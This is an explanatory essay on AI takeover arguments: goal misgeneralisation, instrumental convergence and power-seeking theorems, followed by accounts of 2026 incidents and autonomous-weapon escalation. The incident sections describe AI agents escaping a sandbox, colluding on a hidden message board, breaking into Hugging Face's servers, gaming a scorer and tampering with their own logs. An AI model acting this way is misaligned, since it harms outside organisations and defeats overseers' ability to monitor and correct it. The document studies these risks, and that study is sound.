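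A more technical objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. If objective moral truths exist, a superintelligence could know them, and nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it, then a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. But Dung points out that this link only tells us what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a philosopher who believed in the link would conclude that the machine hadn't really made that judgement, but the link wouldn't have prevented the killing.

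Dung's replies work well against the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but less well against Railton's more modest suggestion that whatever makes a system intelligent will usually give it decent motives too. Researchers can train a system to excel at almost any video-game score, but nobody knows whether every kind of reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and Dung leaves this question open. Orthogonality therefore removes one guarantee of safety, but any reason to expect bad goals has to come from how people train AI.

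### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers train most advanced systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system tries things, a program or a person scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score, or reward, stands in for what the developers want, sometimes poorly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This mismatch between the reward and what the developers want is called reward mis-specification. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same problem in a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

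Training can also produce the wrong goal even when the reward is right. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

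A similar test in *CoinRun* (2023) shows how easy it is to miss a wrongly learned goal. After training on 100,000 levels, an agent picked up the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels. A baseline agent, used to check how often the coin might be picked up in passing, got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent wasn't looking for the coin and would carry on moving right, past it, but its score could be mistaken for partial success.

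More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins were scattered across the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to go after coins anywhere. The original levels had given it no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand wall, because both were in the same place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" when the two goals lead to different behaviour. In a game about collecting chests, for example, an agent that also values keys does fairly well with 3 keys and 10 chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests it wastes time on long detours for keys.

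The most important test of whether a superintelligence has the goals its developers intended would be a real opportunity to take over, and nobody can safely include one in training. Developers can simulate such an opportunity, but a capable system may recognise the simulation.

Both experiments used very simple agents, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how far an AI's goals would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss. He thinks no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to either.

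Thorstad also thinks that language models have weakened the argument. When people expected to write an AI's goals as formulas, it was natural to worry that the AI would take them too literally, but models trained on vast amounts of human writing can infer what an instruction leaves unsaid. Thorstad gave Russell's cancer task to GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. It also explained why hoarding keys would be a poor strategy in a game about chests.

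Dung's distinction between understanding values and holding them applies here. Rendall and colleagues add that trainers reward an AI for its behaviour, while its motives remain largely unknown. A model that cared about people would reject the cancer plan, but so would one that had only learned which answers earn approval, so GPT-4o's answer shouldn't be treated as proof of good motives. But Thorstad is also right that the older examples depended on agents too simple to understand their task. Anyone who expects much more capable systems to fail in a similar way needs evidence from such systems, preferably from how they act when given real tasks and real access, because a conversation about ethics can't settle the question.

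### Power as a means to other ends

An AI could come into conflict with people even if its goal has nothing to do with them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means, or "instrumental values", would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. These values are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

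He lists five such values: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. People might try to do either, and the machine could use the matter in their bodies and the resources around them. Giving an AI a limited goal might not prevent this. An AI asked for exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as the checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued.

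Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence, and one that wants others to trust its promises may have reason to change its own goals. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of getting them. The pi machine might even treat people well for as long as that produced more digits. Bostrom worries that it would act against them as soon as it expected to do better without them.

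The thesis begins with what would help an agent and ends with what agents will do. Thorstad separates three claims:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

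Goal realisation is easy to accept, but it doesn't establish goal pursuit. Thorstad would benefit from more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Catastrophic goal pursuit is an even stronger claim. Most people seek a little power, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

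Other philosophers question the thesis itself. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes one of Bostrom's five values, arguing that an agent doesn't have to preserve its goals to be rational about means and ends.

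### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that having goals normally leads to seeking power. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

An agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good, and the other keeps it running, after which it can settle permanently into outcome A, B or C. The agent plans perfectly and cares only about its average reward over the very long run.

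Four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to shutdown, A, B and C in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In six of these, shutdown gets the 10, so the agent should shut down. In the other 18, A, B or C gets the 10, so the agent should stay on and collect it. Three quarters of the reward orderings therefore favour avoiding shutdown, whatever the exact numbers, as long as they differ. With 99 outcomes besides shutdown, the share would be 99 per cent.

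Turner and colleagues' proof covers far more complicated environments, including some that involve chance. It relies mainly on the fact that whenever a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes staying on the best choice. Staying on is therefore best in at least as many of the possible rearrangements of rewards as shutdown is.

They also define power mathematically, as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from its current state, s:

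Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that a perfect agent could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The patience factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives future rewards more weight. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If every reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, so an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power in this sense.

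The proof is sound, but it applies to an idealised agent that always makes the best possible choice in a fully observable world with a finite number of states. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent is extremely patient. In the example, an agent that cared only about the next moment would be equally likely to prefer either button. "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, but developers don't choose among these rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also only conjecture that the tendency to avoid shutdown extends to gathering resources at others' expense.

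Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a 2022 theorem that covers more ways of making decisions, and a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But their argument is also mathematics about possible goals and includes no measurements of real systems.

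Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that an AI would pursue its goals in ways that are catastrophic for humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to. Power, as the theorem defines it, only means being well placed to pursue one's goals, and an agent could use it for harmless ones, such as saving the whales.

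He also shows how easily the counting can give the opposite result. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland had ten states, the best outcome would lie there in 10 of every 13 orderings, so most agents should go in. Either developers can remove the danger by offering AI a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of outcomes.

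Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those numbers would make some crime his best option, the same share that favoured avoiding shutdown in the example above. This doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign him values at random. Likewise, if a superintelligence had learned to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, that wouldn't be mere luck, even if its training had been far from perfect.

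This objection seems decisive against using the theorem as a forecast. The counting could still matter where training does not determine a preference, as happened with the coin and the wall, but someone would first have to show which preferences training leaves undetermined in a real system.

### A superintelligence with random desires

Gallow reaches a similar conclusion even after granting the assumption that Thorstad rejects. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia with random desires. We have no reason to expect her to like one possible world more than another, and we can't infer from how much she likes one how much she likes any other. If she faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are.

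When Sia has more acts to choose from, or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. She leans towards acts with more predictable results. She also leans towards keeping her current desires. In his example, if she changes them, she will later choose prize *a*, but if she keeps them, she can choose whichever of *a* and *b* she prefers. On his assumptions, she keeps them two times in three. Finally, she leans towards acts that leave her more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues would expect.

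But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A bias towards keeping options open can even make survival less likely. Suppose Sia, a superintelligence with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Roulette can lead to more choices, so her random desires make her more likely to play. Eliminating humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since other thinking beings tend to create decisions for her. And an act can remain unlikely even when a bias makes it more likely. People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but a given person will probably choose neither. Gallow concludes that these biases don't make existential catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

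In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow said the natural place to object was the way he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires. Real systems won't have random desires. Training could make them much safer than Sia if done well, or much more dangerous if it rewarded conquest, so his result doesn't show that any particular system is safe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because people can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The takeover scenario involves such agents, so its claims about their goals become more plausible if its claims about their capabilities are right.

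### Replies to the sceptics

Clark tries to avoid the argument over random desires. If an AI's goal takes time to achieve, people who can shut the AI down or change its goal make success less likely. An AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction therefore has some reason to weaken their control over it, other things being equal. Clark concedes that this argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what the AI will do.

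The argument applies even to an AI that cares about human welfare. Such an AI wouldn't kill everyone, but it might manipulate the few people able to override it, leaving humanity comfortable but permanently disempowered. An AI that was unsure of its goal, or expected to learn from correction, would have a reason to let people override it.

Another reply is that catastrophe is worth preventing even if it isn't the default outcome. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The takeover scenario also doesn't require a wide range of agents to seek power catastrophically, since one could be enough if nothing could stop it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought the evidence was too weak to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. They also report that 40 per cent of AI researchers surveyed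 that year put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more.

High stakes can't replace evidence for the probability. Without some reason to think the chance is 1 per cent and not one in a trillion, multiplying the probability by the stakes could justify alarm about almost any imaginable disaster. Thorstad adds that attention to AI risk competes with attention to poverty and global health, and thinks the present level of concern requires a correspondingly strong argument.

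Competition might make power-seeking more common than we would expect from either random desires or careful training. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and expect states that don't put power first to lose influence to states that do. Disaster could follow even if every system did what its owners wanted. The objection about shuffled rewards doesn't apply here, because people favour power-seeking on purpose. But a government that wants AI to win power for it also has good reason to reject AI that might take its power. Competition should therefore favour obedience as well, at least where owners can tell whether it is real.

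### What the argument has to assume

For a superintelligence to act against humanity in the way the takeover scenario describes, all of the following have to be true:

- It pursues goals over long periods. Gallow notes that a machine might play chess, manage money and direct air traffic without wanting anything, as most existing technology does.
- Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and they don't find out in time.
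- The difference is large enough for it to accept the disempowerment of everyone as a price worth paying.
- More power keeps being useful to it. If it only wanted to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world would waste time.
- It expects to do better by taking power than by cooperating, even after allowing for the cost and the chance of failure.

Orthogonality means a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with human interests, and the tomato and coin experiments show that unintended goals do arise in AI systems. It is much less certain how far a superintelligence's goals would differ from the intended ones, and most of the disagreement between Thorstad and the people he criticises is about this.

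## What the behaviour of existing AI systems shows

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI left a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through a task in many steps. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. The record of the incident is unusually full because the models write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI let outside investigators read that reasoning.

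### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no access to the open internet.

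Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and a few coordinated it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release,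 and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, already in public use.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed on 19 July.

There had been earlier warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a previous message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that it didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's repair wiped the old message board, and the tests restarted on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem hadn't grasped that agents were cooperating. People can therefore fix the fault they notice and miss the more dangerous one, which qualifies Carlsmith's hope that they would correct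 course after early failures.

### What the agents were trying to do

Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports said they wanted to steal the answers, but METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the answer as well as whether it was correct.

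METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many gave more than one.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
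| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents didn't need the attack to pass the test. OpenAI's version didn't check their methods, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

Many of them recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, saying this would manipulate a real person. But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. METR's search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

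At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent succeeded, though METR found only small trials. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, but very little about deceiving people. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators rely on the same records.

The incident gives mixed support to instrumental convergence. The agents looked for access and login details that might be useful later, much as the thesis predicts. But some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. That doesn't look like a drive for survival, although stopping may do little harm to an agent's goals if hundreds of copies continue the same project.

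METR's account has limits. The records were so long that METR's three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR can't rule out that it was deliberately misleading. The investigation also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour.

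OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced this behaviour. This is the same kind of problem as the tomato-watering agent with a bucket on its head, but in a system that can break into a company's computers. OpenAI also thinks the secret communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work in teams. The habit of cooperating seems to have carried over to situations where it was forbidden.

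### Incidents at other organisations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time.

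Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. These cases are weaker evidence of a willingness to do harm, because a model that believed this would have thought its targets were simulated. They do show that a model can cause real damage without meaning to.

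After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Most of those records probably gave the model little chance to do anything similar, so the result doesn't mean that the risk is four in 481 million. Anthropic's original search, which found three of the cases, covered about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access.

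UK AISI describes another case in which a model was given a hacking task that a setup error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently assess its abilities.

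### Experiments on escape and scheming

An incident shows what happened once, under one set of conditions. Experiments can repeat a situation and change one detail at a time.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. The model gets a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did.

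Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is more heavily safeguarded. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was less prone to escape from sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests.

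Improvement from one model to the next suggests that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour once they know to look for it. The instructions and software around a model also affect how often it behaves this way. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report security flaws, cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

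These results count against the idea that current models have a fixed drive to escape, since explaining the rules would presumably not remove such a drive. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for systems that run millions of tasks. If an agent escaped once in every 1,000 tasks, reducing the rate a hundredfold would still leave ten escapes in every million tasks.

Researchers say a model is "scheming" when it secretly pursues goals its developers don't want while appearing to cooperate, which is more specific than cheating or leaving a sandbox. In *Evaluating and understanding scheming propensity in LLM agents* (2026), Hopman and colleagues gave agents realistic opportunities to scheme and found that they rarely did, even with strong incentives. Instructions written to make an agent more single-minded could raise the rate sharply, while small changes to the setup could lower it again.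 A high rate in one experiment may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions as much as the model.

### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90 of 100 test scenarios. It behaves perfectly in those 90, then misbehaves in 3 of the other 10. Its published misbehaviour rate would be 3 per cent, but its rate when it thinks the situation is real would be 30 per cent. A second model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of cases, whether or not it suspects a test, would get the same score, although the first model would be much more dangerous in use.

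Models can also behave worse in tests than they would in real use. A model that concludes a scenario is fictional may do something drastic because nobody can get hurt. Researchers therefore can't correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

The encouraging result for Mythos 5.2 comes from controlled tests, so the same doubt applies. Researchers can compare the cases in which a model mentions that it may be in a test with those in which it doesn't, but a model may mention the possibility without believing it, or suspect a test without mentioning it. And if a model almost always mentions the possibility, very few cases without such a mention are left for comparison.

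The problem is worst with the patient system Carlsmith worries about, which would probably also be the best at recognising a test. A safe system would produce good results too, so they aren't evidence of scheming, but they become less useful for telling safe systems from scheming ones as models become more capable.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

No developer can train a system on every situation it will meet, so safety depends on whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to very different ones.

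*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, found that good behaviour learned in training sometimes carries over to new situations. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to almost nothing on a test in which they faced a fictional dilemma themselves, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

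Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the models' scores on that test but not their behaviour in separate audits. The CoinRun agent failed in a similar way when researchers moved the coin. The broader training may have worked better because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as giving examples of it.

These results are encouraging, but they come from particular tests on older models. The takeover argument requires good behaviour to fail in only one important situation, so a convincing reply would have to show that good behaviour carries over even to situations nobody has been able to test. The experiments so far are far from showing this.

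### Over-eager agents or early power-seeking

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, several experts objected to headlines saying that its AI had "gone rogue". In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compared the agents to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open, which will go to the park down the road if the easiest ball to find is there. Alan Woodward, another cybersecurity professor, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the system did what people asked and found a way to cheat.

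Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames OpenAI. She says basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of AI having its own intentions conveniently excuses the company while making its products look powerful.

In the tests that led to its agents breaching Hugging Face, OpenAI had told the models to hack, given them impossible tasks and removed safeguards. It also wasn't running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning. OpenAI says the current version of that monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Better containment might have prevented the attack regardless of the agents' goals.

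METR's later findings weaken the comparison with a dog, which doesn't know that the park is out of bounds. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and the instructions told them to use only the intended weakness. They already had the answers and kept attacking to deceive the scorer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own.

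Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts most of Buckley's account of the events but finds his conclusion misleading, because the machine in the classic thought experiments about AI risk also keeps the goal people gave it and pursues it by means they would never have approved. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that "only doing what it was told" is a poor defence. The takeover argument has never required an AI to develop hatred or a mysterious new purpose, so on this point the critics of the headlines have answered a claim that isn't part of it.

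An AI takeover would require more than this incident shows. The agents worked on their scheme for days, and some passed their notes to other agents when their own runs were ending, but everything they did seems to have been connected with passing a test. METR found no plan to gain power over people, and the agents put little effort into hiding from people. The incident also doesn't show how much harm they would have accepted. One agent kept attacking Hugging Face but, for ethical reasons, avoided restarting or deleting its servers.

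The behaviour is best understood as an early form of some parts of the takeover scenario. Capable systems broke rules they understood, acquired access they weren't supposed to have, cooperated on a large scale and tried to deceive a system that was checking their work. No system in these incidents or experiments has shown a lasting goal that would make disempowering humanity worthwhile. Thorstad's objection that the known examples of misaligned goals are too simple to be informative is now much weaker, but he is still right that none comes close to a catastrophic goal.

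### Assessments of loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, before these incidents became public. It concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control irreversibly, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use.

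The companies became more cautious over the summer. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said its models' current capabilities made loss-of-control incidents possible. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. This judgement is based partly on experience with earlier models and on the results of alignment tests. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow larger.

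## How autonomous weapons could lead to uncontrolled war

Even weapons that follow their instructions exactly could draw their owners into a war that nobody wanted, because the people who wrote the instructions could not foresee how the other side's weapons would respond.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses essentially this definition. The weapon's sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

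Such a weapon doesn't have to contain any AI. Landmines meet the definition, and so do some of the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that steers itself towards a target a person has chosen doesn't meet it, and neither does software that only recommends targets.

Suppose a drone finds a lorry that matches its target profile. With a human "in the loop", it waits until an operator approves the strike. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless the operator vetoes the strike in time. With the human "out of the loop", it attacks and nobody can stop it.

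The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers the last two cases. The Pentagon requires only that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Many people believe that American policy requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

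The categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it's unclear whether a person or the swarm has selected the targets.

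A single drone can also move from one category to another. The arms company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. New orders or a software update could remove that step without changing the drone's appearance.

Human approval can also become a formality. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that operators under fire may have only seconds to check a target that a computer suggests, and that people under such pressure tend to trust the machine. It also describes Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly chose the score above which someone became a target. Lavender doesn't fire anything, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but a person who approves whatever such a system suggests adds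 little control.

### From faster weapons to a war nobody controls

The most obvious reason for armies to hand decisions to machines is speed. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. If one side's drones fire as soon as they identify a target, an enemy whose drones wait for human permission will lose some of them in the meantime. Jamming is another reason, because a drone that needs permission can't fire once its radio link fails.

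The case for removing people from strike decisions is strongest where many weapons must act almost at once, as in defence against a swarm. An operator who takes ten seconds to check a target can approve 360 strikes an hour, so 28 operators could approve 10,000 strikes in an hour. Approving that many in one minute would take almost 1,700 operators.

But this only explains why armies would delegate the decision to shoot back. A decision to invade, or to bomb a capital, can usually wait until people have discussed it. For autonomous weapons to lead to uncontrolled war, many small automatic decisions would have to add up to a large one.

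Autonomous weapons could lead to uncontrolled war if opposing systems interact badly. An army can test its drones against one another, but not against the enemy's latest software, which the enemy keeps secret. For example, one side's drones might spread out whenever they lose contact with base, while the other side's drones treat spreading out as preparation for an attack. Each design is sensible, but a radio fault could lead the two sides to start shooting. Grey and Segerie warn that systems that pass every test alone could produce catastrophic results together, although their main illustration comes from the stock market.

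Countries may also be more willing to start wars if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Grey and Segerie cite studies suggesting that being able to rely on autonomous systems has this effect. But while countries can take more risks with machines, they can accept losing them more easily too, which can help to end a clash. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may save lives only temporarily, however, since a country that runs out of them can still send soldiers.

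In the last step, the war escalates faster than people can judge how to respond. Soldiers can slow a war down by refusing orders, feeling pity or getting tired. Researchers have studied how AI would behave in the place of soldiers or leaders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders who could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

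These results are a reason to keep language models out of decisions about war, but they are weak evidence about drones. The models were playing a text game, which they may have recognised as fiction, and all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. The software that flies a drone doesn't decide foreign policy, so it could escalate a war only within limits set by people.

### The comparison with the 2010 crash

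A flash war is a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in well under an hour. Automatic trading contributed to the crash. Programs sold because prices were falling, which pushed prices down further and prompted more sales. In a flash war, each attack would similarly trigger the next.

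Markets have authorities that can stop all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards, but no authority can reliably stop two opposing armies, and deaths cannot be reversed. During the crash, an automatic five-second pause in a major futures market gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades at the most absurd prices, and regulators introduced new trading halts for individual shares.

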